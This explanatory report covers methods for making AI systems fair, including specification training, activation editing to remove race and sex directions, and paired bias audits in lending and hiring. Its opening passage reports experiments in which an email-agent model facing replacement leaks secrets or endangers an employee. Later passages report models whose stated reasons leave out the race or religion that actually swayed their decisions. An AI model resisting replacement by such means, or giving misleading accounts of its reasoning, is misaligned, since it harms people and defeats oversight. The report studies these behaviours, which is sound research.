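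Li and colleagues then tried a more serious case. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. The specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a good end may not justify the means, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The examples of good conduct were short conversations in which the model used no tools. These are the average rates of misconduct:

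| Model | Before | Examples with written reasoning | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The middle column follows the first stage of deliberative alignment but leaves out its round of trial and error. Neither documents nor examples alone came close to the results in the last column. The documents also reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the kind of example.

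The advantage can disappear with enough examples, though. When Qwen3-32B was trained on up to 80,000 examples with written reasoning, its misconduct fell to nearly zero with or without the documents. The test was then too easy to show whether the documents still helped, so a developer with plenty of good examples may gain less from them than the table suggests.

### Should a specification contain more reasons or more rules?

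A bank with five rules about fair lending could explain each rule or divide it into more detailed ones. To compare these options, Li and colleagues wrote three specifications that shared five rules. The first stated the rules without explanation. The second added the values and motives behind them. The third added detailed subrules instead, and was as long as the second. All three used the same amount of training data.

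Adding subrules and adding explanations both reduced misconduct, so detail can partly substitute for explanation. Explanations did more to prevent one fault, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify something harmful. With the rules alone, this appeared in 20 per cent of cases for Qwen2.5 and 6 per cent for Qwen3. Subrules lowered the figures to 12 and 2 per cent, and explanations lowered them to 2 and 0 per cent.

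Lending rules can be misused in the same way. A model given only the rule "protect customers from debts they cannot repay" might use it to justify rejecting everyone from a district with many defaults. That reading is harder to justify if the model is also told that the rule exists to protect each borrower from a loan she herself cannot afford. A specific rule about districts would also prevent the misuse, but someone would have to foresee the problem.

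### When the examples contradict the document

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that this kind of training is easy to undo. Their models act as dispatchers who choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. The researchers trained some models on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and others on documents about dispatchers who follow a seven-clause charter based on egalitarian principles, even when the ship it favours costs more. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which profit and the charter favoured the same ship.

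When the two conflicted in later tests, the models followed their documents. The charter-trained version of GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, chose the ship the charter favoured 90 per cent of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones that clearly favoured profit. The rate dropped to 13 per cent, although the model had been trained on 190 million tokens about the charter.

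The 164 examples had so much influence because the other 98 per cent fitted both motives and didn't show which one should take priority. If the bank's model learns from a fair-lending policy and then from past decisions that mostly fit both fairness and prejudice, a few openly prejudiced decisions could likewise outweigh the policy.

Talking to the model would not have revealed the change, because the model with the 164 conflicting examples endorsed the charter about as often as the model without them. In a separate experiment with reward training, a charter-trained model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the profitable ship anyway.

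The documents were also a poor substitute for missing examples. When the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model not trained on documents about the charter. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The benefit shrank further when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone following them.

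Baines and colleagues found that reward training removed most of the documents' effect on behaviour, while Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit persisted after it. The rewards probably account for much of the difference. Anthropic's team rewarded harmless behaviour, which agrees with its constitution, whereas the dispatchers' rewards fitted profit and the charter equally well. Baines and colleagues also used a deliberately simple training process and note that the leading companies' methods may differ. The experiments suggest that teaching reasons reinforces examples and rewards that agree with them, but doesn't reliably overcome those that conflict with them.

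### An agent whose reasons people can read

All these methods store the reasons in the parameters, where people cannot inspect them. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes an agent that learns its task by trial and error but keeps its moral reasons in a separate list. The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It could knock anyone it meets on the bridge into the river, and anyone already in the water will drown unless the agent rescues them.

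The list links facts to obligations:

```
If a person is in the water, rescue them.
If a person is on the bridge, do not push them off.
If both apply and conflict, follow whichever has priority.
```

These are default rules in a formal system from the philosopher John Horty, and each holds unless a higher-priority rule defeats it. The agent starts without some of the rules, so it may pass a drowning person and carry on with its delivery. A moral judge, who could represent the people with a stake in the system, then tells it that the drowning person was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds the rule. The judge's corrections can teach it priorities in the same way.

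Separate components turn obligations into behaviour. One technique, called shielding, blocks any action that would push someone off the bridge. Rescuing somebody takes a series of skilled movements, so a neural network learns them through rewards. The decision to attempt a rescue is transparent, even though the network that carries it out is opaque.

This arrangement addresses the problem of the dispatcher that quoted its charter but ignored it, because here the agent's obligations are supposed to constrain what it does. It also lets people correct priorities they reject. For example, if the agent learned to rank rescue above not pushing, it could knock one person into the river to reach another. Dargasz considers this arguably justifiable, but someone who disagrees could find the ranking in the list and change it.

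Dargasz's prototype worked in initial simulations, where a program acted as the judge, though the tests also revealed limitations. The larger difficulty is that the agent must recognise the facts its rules refer to. "A person is in the water" is easy to define in a small simulated world, but the bank would need a fact such as "these two applicants are equally qualified", which is much harder to define.

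### What the companies' specifications require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish specifications that combine firm rules with room for judgement. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Its root-level rules rank highest, and nobody outside the company can override them. Rules that OpenAI can vary between products come next, followed by instructions from developers such as our bank, then instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which the model may set aside when the context calls for it.

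In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model may point out consequences a user has overlooked, but should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually want as the user's decision.

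Care is the closest of the five values to fairness, which is not named among them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Uphold fairness" among the rules of an earlier version. The 2025 document also commits OpenAI to not letting anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion", and Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left this set of commitments unchanged. A bank that ordered a model to reject everyone from one district might well breach that commitment, and if the order amounted to illegal discrimination, it would also conflict with the root-level rules against breaking the law.

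Anthropic's constitution relies more on judgement. The version published in January 2026 contains a short list of hard constraints that no instruction can override, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. For nearly everything else, Anthropic explains its reasons and asks the model to weigh the considerations itself. Discrimination is not among the hard constraints, but the constitution includes fairness, justice and equality among the values to weigh. Anthropic also tells Claude to refuse to help a business discriminate illegally against its users, whatever the business's instructions. If a loan officer pastes an applicant's file into the system, the applicant is not a user, so her protection would depend more on the model's judgement.

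None of these provisions specifies whether a bank should equalise wrong refusals or make refusals equally reliable, so the bank would have to add its own standard. A model may also behave differently from what its specification intends. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model excessively flattering, although OpenAI's specification prohibited this. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the 2026 version either.

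### From blackmail to lending

None of these experiments measured discrimination. The Anthropic studies counted blackmail, sabotage and similar acts in fictional scenarios, and the egalitarian charter governed imaginary trading ships. The results may not hold for lending, because discrimination differs from blackmail in a way that matters for this method.

A model that considers blackmail faces a visible choice, and a reader can judge its conduct from one transcript, but unequal treatment often appears only when a reader compares two transcripts. In Demir and colleagues' experiment, a model gave white and Black users different savings advice even though it could already state the right principle. Neither conversation presented it with a dilemma, so more practice at reasoning through dilemmas might not have helped.

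Teaching the reasons looks more promising for cases where equal treatment would be unfair. A model that has learned only "treat everyone alike" cannot identify when an exception is due. If it has also learned that the rule exists to prevent unjustified disadvantage, it might infer that a blind applicant needs a different application form.

Researchers could test both possibilities with existing methods. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses training on synthetic documents to teach compassion for animals, so the technique isn't limited to self-preservation. A fairness version could teach three copies of a model the same lending rules, giving the first only the rules, the second the rules with reasons, and the third the rules with detailed subrules. All three would train on the same mortgage examples. Researchers would then use matched prompts to compare the copies' advice on savings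 and debt, which the examples didn't cover, and include questions where the right answer depends on a person's group.

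## Can an unfair influence be found and removed inside the model?

A language model can state a principle of fair lending and still treat applicants differently, so teaching it the principle may not be enough. As the model processes an application, engineers can also find the internal numbers that represent the applicant's race or sex and change them before they affect the decision. In 2025 two researchers did this with four openly available models and almost closed the gaps between groups in a hiring test. But the method removes only influences that someone has specified, and it can't show that no others remain.

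### Activations and directions

Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular case. They change from one applicant to the next, while the parameters stay the same. In the four-weight loan system, the −0.3 on missed payments was a parameter, and the borrower's total of 0.20 was the closest thing to an activation. A language model computes thousands of activations in each layer for every word fragment it reads.

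A single activation seldom reveals much, but researchers can treat a list of activations as a point in space, with one dimension for each number. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in that space. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) traces this idea to a 2016 study of word2vec, a system that represents each word as a list of numbers. The study combined differences such as "she" minus "he" and "woman" minus "man" into a gender direction, then measured how far other words lay along it. It also found that word2vec related "man" to "computer programmer" as it related "woman" to "homemaker".

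Suppose a layer of the bank's model had only two activations. Over many applications with typically male names they average (7, 1), and over the same applications with typically female names they average (4, 5). The difference is

(7, 1) − (4, 5) = (3, −4)

which has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Dividing by the length gives the gender direction, (0.6, −0.8). To find how far along this direction a point lies, multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

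male average: 0.6 × 7 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.4

female average: 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 5 = −1.6

The midpoint is 0.9. Now John's application produces the activations (11, 4), which lie at 3.4, or 2.5 beyond the midpoint. The edit moves them back by that amount:

(11, 4) − 2.5 × (0.6, −0.8) = (9.5, 6)

Suppose the same application under the name Joan produces (8, 8), which lies at −1.6 along the gender direction. The edit moves this point 2.5 the other way, also to (9.5, 6). Later layers receive the same numbers for John and Joan, so they cannot treat the two differently. The edit does not change anything at right angles to the gender direction, which might include information about income. Real pairs seldom match this exactly, partly because names also carry hints about age and class.

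### When instructions stopped working

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested language models on screening real résumés from people in information technology. The models decided whether to interview each candidate, and the same résumé was shown with different names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias. In this simple test, the gaps in interview decisions between groups were close to zero, as in earlier studies.

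The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details added, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points, even though the prompt still contained the instructions against bias. The largest average gap in the study was about 12 points. Substantial gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

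Asking the commercial models to write brief reasons first largely removed the racial gap. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only about the top 10 per cent of candidates, and the written reasons never mentioned race or sex.

One of the four instructions explicitly forbade both discriminating against historically disadvantaged groups and favouring them. Under that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash still accepted 52.9 per cent of Black candidates and 42.1 per cent of white candidates for Meta. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description caused the gap, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted it. An employer who ran only the simple test would have concluded that the instructions worked.

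### Moving race and sex to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models, using the midpoint method from the example above. They found the race and gender directions using short invented scenarios rather than résumés, so the hiring test also showed whether the edit worked on new material. They divided each number in the difference between the groups by how much that activation normally varies, so that a few highly variable activations would not dominate the direction. Then, while a model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoints for race and gender in every layer and at every word fragment. They could do this without working out how the model weighed a candidate's experience.

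The table below shows how the racial gaps with Meta's details changed, averaged over the four instructions. The last column shows how far the model's score fell on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Fall in exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
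| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Across all the tests, the average gaps after editing stayed below 2.5 points and were usually below 1.

These averages look a little better than the individual results, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. After the edit, Mistral favoured white candidates by 3.2 points under one instruction and Black candidates by 1.8 under another. Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction. The samples were also small, so a one-point gap amounts to only about two decisions.

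The edit also changed how many people got interviews. Before it, Mistral accepted about 46 per cent of Black candidates and 34 per cent of white candidates. Afterwards it accepted about 33 per cent of each, so nearly all the change came from rejecting more Black candidates. Gemma-3 12B's rates rose from 59 and 48 per cent to about 67 per cent for both groups. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but that doesn't explain why Gemma-3 12B accepted more candidates from both groups. A bank that edited its lending model this way could close the gap between groups but also loosen its lending standard, so it would have to check the overall approval rate as well as the gap.

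In early trials, the researchers set the position along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint. This worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. One likely reason is that a model's normal activations can lie far from zero, so setting the position to zero can give later layers values unlike any that occurred in training. The midpoint at least lies between values that the model produces for real groups.

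### Colleges and addresses

Removing names from a résumé doesn't remove every clue to race. Karvonen and Marks also tested anonymised résumés with an added line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni technology network of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or of Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. Two of the four models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. The edit brought every model's average gap below 2.5 points, although they had not used any colleges to find the race direction.

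A college also signals prestige and region, so the first result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race. The second result is better evidence, because editing the race direction would probably have had little effect on a preference based on prestige.

If a bank's language model infers an applicant's race from an address and then uses the inference, the edit could block that use. But the four-weight loan system had no representation of race, only a learned weight of −0.06 on the address. Editing a race direction would not change that weight, and a large network trained on the same repayment records could also learn to use the address directly. The method can therefore remove discrimination that depends on what a model infers about someone's group, but not the direct influence of a proxy such as the address.

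### Earlier attempts at erasure

Concept erasure means removing a concept from a model's activations. It soon turned out to require removing more than the single direction of the 2016 study. *Is She Even Relevant?* describes a 2020 paper that argued that word representations spread gender over hundreds of directions. The 2020 paper's method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a simple classifier to predict gender from these representations, removes the direction the classifier relied on, and repeats the process with a new classifier trained on what remains.

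A later method, LEACE, makes the groups' average activations identical, which guarantees that no linear classifier (one that computes a weighted sum) can recover the group. But Karvonen and Marks explain that the earlier methods mostly suited models that summarise a whole text in one list of numbers. Today's chatbots produce a new list for every word-fragment, and nobody has labelled each fragment by race or sex.

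Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tried a different approach on two small chatbots. They invented university applicants with grades, activities, recommendation letters, and names that suggested a race. Telling Google's Gemma 2B that discrimination is illegal and unethical made its decisions depend more on race, and other instructions made it reject every applicant.

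They then looked for the part of the activations that represented race. They took two applications, copied a candidate part of the activations from one into the other, and checked whether the decision matched what swapping the names would have produced. They searched for the part that best passed this test and found one with 500 of the 2,048 dimensions. In the layer where it worked best, copying this part gave the expected decision up to 85 per cent of the time.

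Replacing this part with its average over all races cut a measure of racial differences by 57 per cent in an admissions task. Gemma's acceptance rate for Black applicants rose from about 50 to 63 per cent, while the rate for white applicants fell from 62 to 57.5 per cent. The same change cut the measure by 38 per cent in a hiring task.

The edit generalized poorly to new prompts, although editing the race dimensions found in admissions did reduce bias in hiring. When Nguyen and Tan presented the same kind of university application as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit lowered the average acceptance rate from 41 to about 4 per cent. When the application stated the applicant's race outright, editing the race dimensions worked no better than averaging all the activations in the layer. The results for the second chatbot were even weaker.

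Karvonen and Marks's edit kept working under much larger changes to the prompt. They used bigger models, edited every layer instead of one, and moved activations along a single direction for each attribute. Any of these differences might explain the improvement, but their experiments don't show which.

### Routes that an edit can miss

Activations can still reveal an applicant's group even when both groups have the same average. Suppose men's applications produce the activations (1, 1) or (−1, −1), equally often, and women's produce (1, −1) or (−1, 1), equally often. Both groups average (0, 0), so there is no difference in averages to erase, and no weighted sum can separate the groups. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every man and −1 for every woman. A neural network's later layers are nonlinear, so they could detect this pattern.

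Newer methods are also designed to erase such patterns. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests its method on short biographies by training new classifiers after the edit. One predicts the person's gender, to check whether that information can still be recovered, and another predicts the person's profession, to check whether the edit has destroyed other information. If the gender classifier fails, that is good evidence of erasure but not proof, since a better classifier might succeed.

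*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026), which attempts erasure without labels for race or sex, finds that erasing more directions can remove more bias but also makes models worse at their main task. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an overview of research on reading models' internals, explains why the two tend to go together. A model may represent a concept in several ways, so blocking one leaves the others available, while blocking them all damages every other concept that shares those activations. If developers penalise a direction during training while the concept still helps the model earn rewards, the model may learn to represent the concept elsewhere.

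An edit can also backfire. Astral Codex Ten recounts how Anthropic suppressed internal features for security risks and unsafe code in its Claude Mythos model, hoping to make it pursue tasks less aggressively. The model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using those features to identify actions to avoid. Erasing a model's representation of race might similarly weaken its ability to detect discrimination.

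Group membership is sometimes relevant to the right answer, as when a shop must accommodate an employee's hijab. A bank could therefore apply the edit to loan decisions and switch it off for questions about religious accommodation. But Nadeem, Dras and Naseem note in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* that most methods that delete neurons to reduce bias are static, so they cannot be adjusted in this way.

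The bank would also need access to the activations. Karvonen and Marks could edit the Gemma and Mistral models because anyone can download them, but only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have done the same to the commercial models in the study. Someone also has to name the attribute before the model can be edited. The study covered only race (Black and white) and gender (male and female), and editing those directions does not ensure fairness on age, disability or religion.

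### How much of a large model can people read?

Finding an influence that nobody has named would require a more general way of reading the model. Interpretability research aims to provide one, and its prospects are now actively disputed. For years, many neurons, the units inside a network, seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image-recognition model reacted to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks save space by packing unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

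In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. Under the new explanation, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of these sides have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the new view a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

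In the follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on a newer Qwen model and describe what made each neuron respond. Another model, given only a description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since most of it has nothing to do with any given neuron. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.

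Sceptics give a very different estimate. Newsroom America reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings are understood, and that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. ARC sets a demanding standard for understanding a model. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny models trained on simple algorithmic tasks, and the largest one its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed.

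The two estimates differ so much largely because they measure different things. Goodfire's figures concern what individual neurons respond to, while ARC wants a full account of how a network's parts produce its answers. A bank might learn that one neuron responds to the names of poor districts without learning how that neuron and thousands of others led to a refusal. It is also unclear how far the new results apply to the leading companies' models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects some of the work to transfer but points out that those models' designs are not public.

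Partial understanding may still be enough for some purposes. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular problems, using experiments to measure progress. Karvonen and Marks's edit is a good example of that approach, but they had less success detecting bias before it appeared. In an exploratory analysis, they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite activations as a much longer list, mostly zeros, in the hope that each entry, or feature, will stand for one concept. Models with more race and gender features among the strongest influences on their decisions seemed to show larger gaps later, in the realistic tests. But the sample was small, and attempts to predict which instructions against bias would fail gave inconsistent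 results.

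## How can anyone tell whether a system has learned to be fair?

Because nobody can yet read a large network's learned rule, people have to judge its fairness mainly from its decisions. The usual method is a paired audit, which repeats the paired test described earlier over thousands of applications. Audits published in 2026 found small effects of race and sex on decisions in particular tasks. But language models' stated reasoning often omitted these influences, and different tests identified different models as worse.

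### Counting the pairs that split

To test human employers for racial bias, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. In 2004 they reported that résumés with distinctively white names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a similar experiment on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. Each model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

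If a model accepts both candidates in a pair, or rejects both, the pair adds nothing to the gap between the groups. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, therefore uses only the pairs that split. GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, split 1,396 of its 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 of them and only the Black-named candidate in 443, so the gap was

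(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If neither group had an advantage, each split would be like a coin toss and about 698 would go each way. McNemar's statistic measures how far the counts are from an even division:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 = 185.6

Subtracting 1 corrects for applying a smooth curve to whole-number counts. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in 20, and practically never produces one near 185.6. Four pairs that share an advertisement aren't fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also redrew the advertisements at random 2,000 times and recalculated the gap. In 95 per cent of these draws, the gap was between 1.82 and 2.43 points.

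Small gaps take many pairs to detect. A bank would need about 1,000 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's, assuming a similar share of them split. It would need about 45,000 to have the same chance of detecting a gap of 0.37 points, like Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

Testing many models also makes false positives more likely. If none of 14 models favoured either group, and the tests were independent, there would still be a 51 per cent chance that at least one would appear to favour one at the 0.05 threshold. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to 0.0036.

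### A gap that changed direction

The table shows the results for race. A minus sign means the model favoured Black names. The last column applies the stricter threshold.

| Model | Released | Only white name accepted | Only Black name accepted | Gap (points) | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | No |
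| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | No |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | No |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | Yes |
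| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | No |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | No |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | Yes |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | Yes |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later. The correction doesn't affect the pattern.)

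The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 other models tested for this favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by the most, at 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past equal treatment and then brought them back toward it. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, moving from +2.12 in 2023 to −0.61 in 2024 and roughly zero in 2026. Training might overshoot if the people who rate a model's answers penalise anything that looks like prejudice against Black applicants but rarely notice the reverse, because their ratings would keep pushing the model in the same direction even after it reached equal treatment.

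The evidence for this is thin, though. The claim that models used to favour white names rests on a single model from 2023. The study didn't compare any model before and after its post-training, which would test the cause directly. There is no general return to neutrality either, since GLM-5.1, the newest model in the table, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The two Llama models came out four months apart and differ by almost three points, so size may matter as much as date. The reward model that Demir and colleagues examined scored answers higher for white users and for men, so reward training doesn't always push models in the direction this explanation requires.

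The models also had to answer in one word, with the GPT-5 model's hidden reasoning switched off. The gap may be different if an employer lets a model reason or adds details about the company to the prompt, as Karvonen and Marks found before they tried their internal edit.

A gap in percentage points can be misleading by itself. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 91 per cent of all candidates, so a gap of 2.12 points gave white-named candidates about 2 per cent more interviews, but it rejected Black-named candidates roughly a quarter more often than white-named ones. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, employers called back very few people, so a gap of about 3.2 points meant about 50 per cent more callbacks for white names.

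A gap near zero can be misleading too. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo. The newer model favoured each group about equally often, so it treats the groups alike on average, which is what most laws and statistical standards concern. But counterfactual fairness concerns each applicant individually, and GPT-5.4-mini may be no better than its predecessor by that standard. Some of the differences may be random variation, which auditors can estimate by submitting an identical application twice.

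### Influences that the model does not mention

An auditor who changes only names will learn only about names. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for other influences, and looked in particular for ones that a model's stated reasoning leaves out. Their method works like this:

1. A language model reads 30 varied applications and lists features that might affect a decision. It doesn't see any decisions.
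2. Another model writes two versions of each application, one that has the feature and one that lacks it. A third model throws out features whose two versions differ in some other way as well, which removed 42 per cent of the candidates.
3. The model under test decides on the original applications and gives its reasons. If it cites a feature in more than 30 per cent of them, the procedure drops that feature, because the influence is already in the open.
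4. The model then decides on the paired versions, in growing batches. The procedure again drops any feature that the reasons cite in more than 30 per cent of the pairs that split.
5. McNemar's test, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of features, picks out those that push decisions one way. The procedure stops early when a result is already clear or a feature has almost no chance of reaching significance.

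The team tried this on seven models released in 2025, testing them on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 invented loan applications. In one loan test, the two versions of each application differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

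Ethnicity had a larger effect on the same model, 6.0 points in favour of minority applicants, and the reasons given for its decisions almost never mentioned it. One applicant was a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of 156,564 dollars. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model refused it, citing an implausible income for a janitor and possible fraud. When it described him as African American, the model approved it, citing a strong income. The suspicion about his income was reasonable, but it appeared in only one version. A loan officer who read either explanation alone would probably have accepted it.

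The search also found influences that few auditors would have thought to test. Gemma 3 27B approved applications written in a formal style 4.4 points more often than casual ones with the same finances, and it favoured applicants with better English by 4.8 points. The method only establishes that a feature changes decisions, so people have to judge whether that is unfair. A bank would have trouble defending either preference, because both may disadvantage immigrants and people with less schooling, and neither has much to do with repaying a loan.

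To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B through its instructions. They told it to hide 40 of them and state another 40 openly. The method found 34 of the hidden biases and correctly set aside all the open ones.

However, if a model writes that an applicant's religion is irrelevant, the procedure counts religion as mentioned and may drop it, even if religion then changes the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote such statements, in one case describing demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Its shorter list of hidden influences therefore reflects how often it mentioned these details and doesn't establish that it was fairer. The procedure also can't find a feature that the first model never proposes.

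### Ten tests and no agreed ranking

A bank choosing between two models might buy the one with the better fairness score. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) tested in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* whether such scores are a reliable way to compare models. They rebuilt ten audit tools and ran them all on the same ten models, most from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The main experiment was about gender and occupations.

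Eight of the ten tools detected bias. The other two, BBQ and BiasAsker, use questions about stereotypes that are so direct that the models nearly always gave a neutral answer. Developers may have trained the models to avoid bias on such questions, and training on material similar to a test can raise the score without improving behavior elsewhere.

To measure whether the tools agreed on which models were worse, Guey and colleagues used Kendall's W. Each tool ranks the models, and the ranks for each model are added up. Then

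W = spread of the totals / largest possible spread

where the spread is the sum of squared distances from the average total. Suppose three tools rank three models. If all three produce the same order, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, the spread is 9 + 0 + 9 = 18, and W is 1. If one tool reverses the order, the totals are 5, 6 and 7, the spread is 2, and W falls to 2/18, or 0.11.

Agreement among the eight working tools, measured by W, was 0.07. Shuffling the ranks at random gives 0.12 on average, so the tools agreed no better than chance. The ranking included only nine models and left out Claude Sonnet 4, which refused one of the tests. With so few models, the study could have missed weak agreement, but it would have detected the strong agreement that a buyer would need.

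The team added six older or smaller models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, to test whether the models were just too similar to rank. For some tools, the two halves of the questions then ranked the models more similarly. But the tools still did not agree with one another, even on the six weaker models alone. Guey and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools measure different things, and the direction of the bias supports this. Models mostly chose the woman when they had to choose between two equal candidates, but they followed the usual stereotypes about men's and women's jobs when they invented a character for an occupation or worked out whom a pronoun referred to. Mistral Large had the highest stereotype score of the ten on the pronoun test and a score of zero on the hiring test.

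The contrast was even sharper for social class. When the models had to choose between candidates from elite and working-class backgrounds, they picked the working-class one in 273 of 278 decisions, but the characters they invented still leaned toward the stereotype. Age was the only trait on which the tools seemed to agree about the ranking, and that agreement was no longer statistically significant once the team excluded tools on which the models hardly differed.

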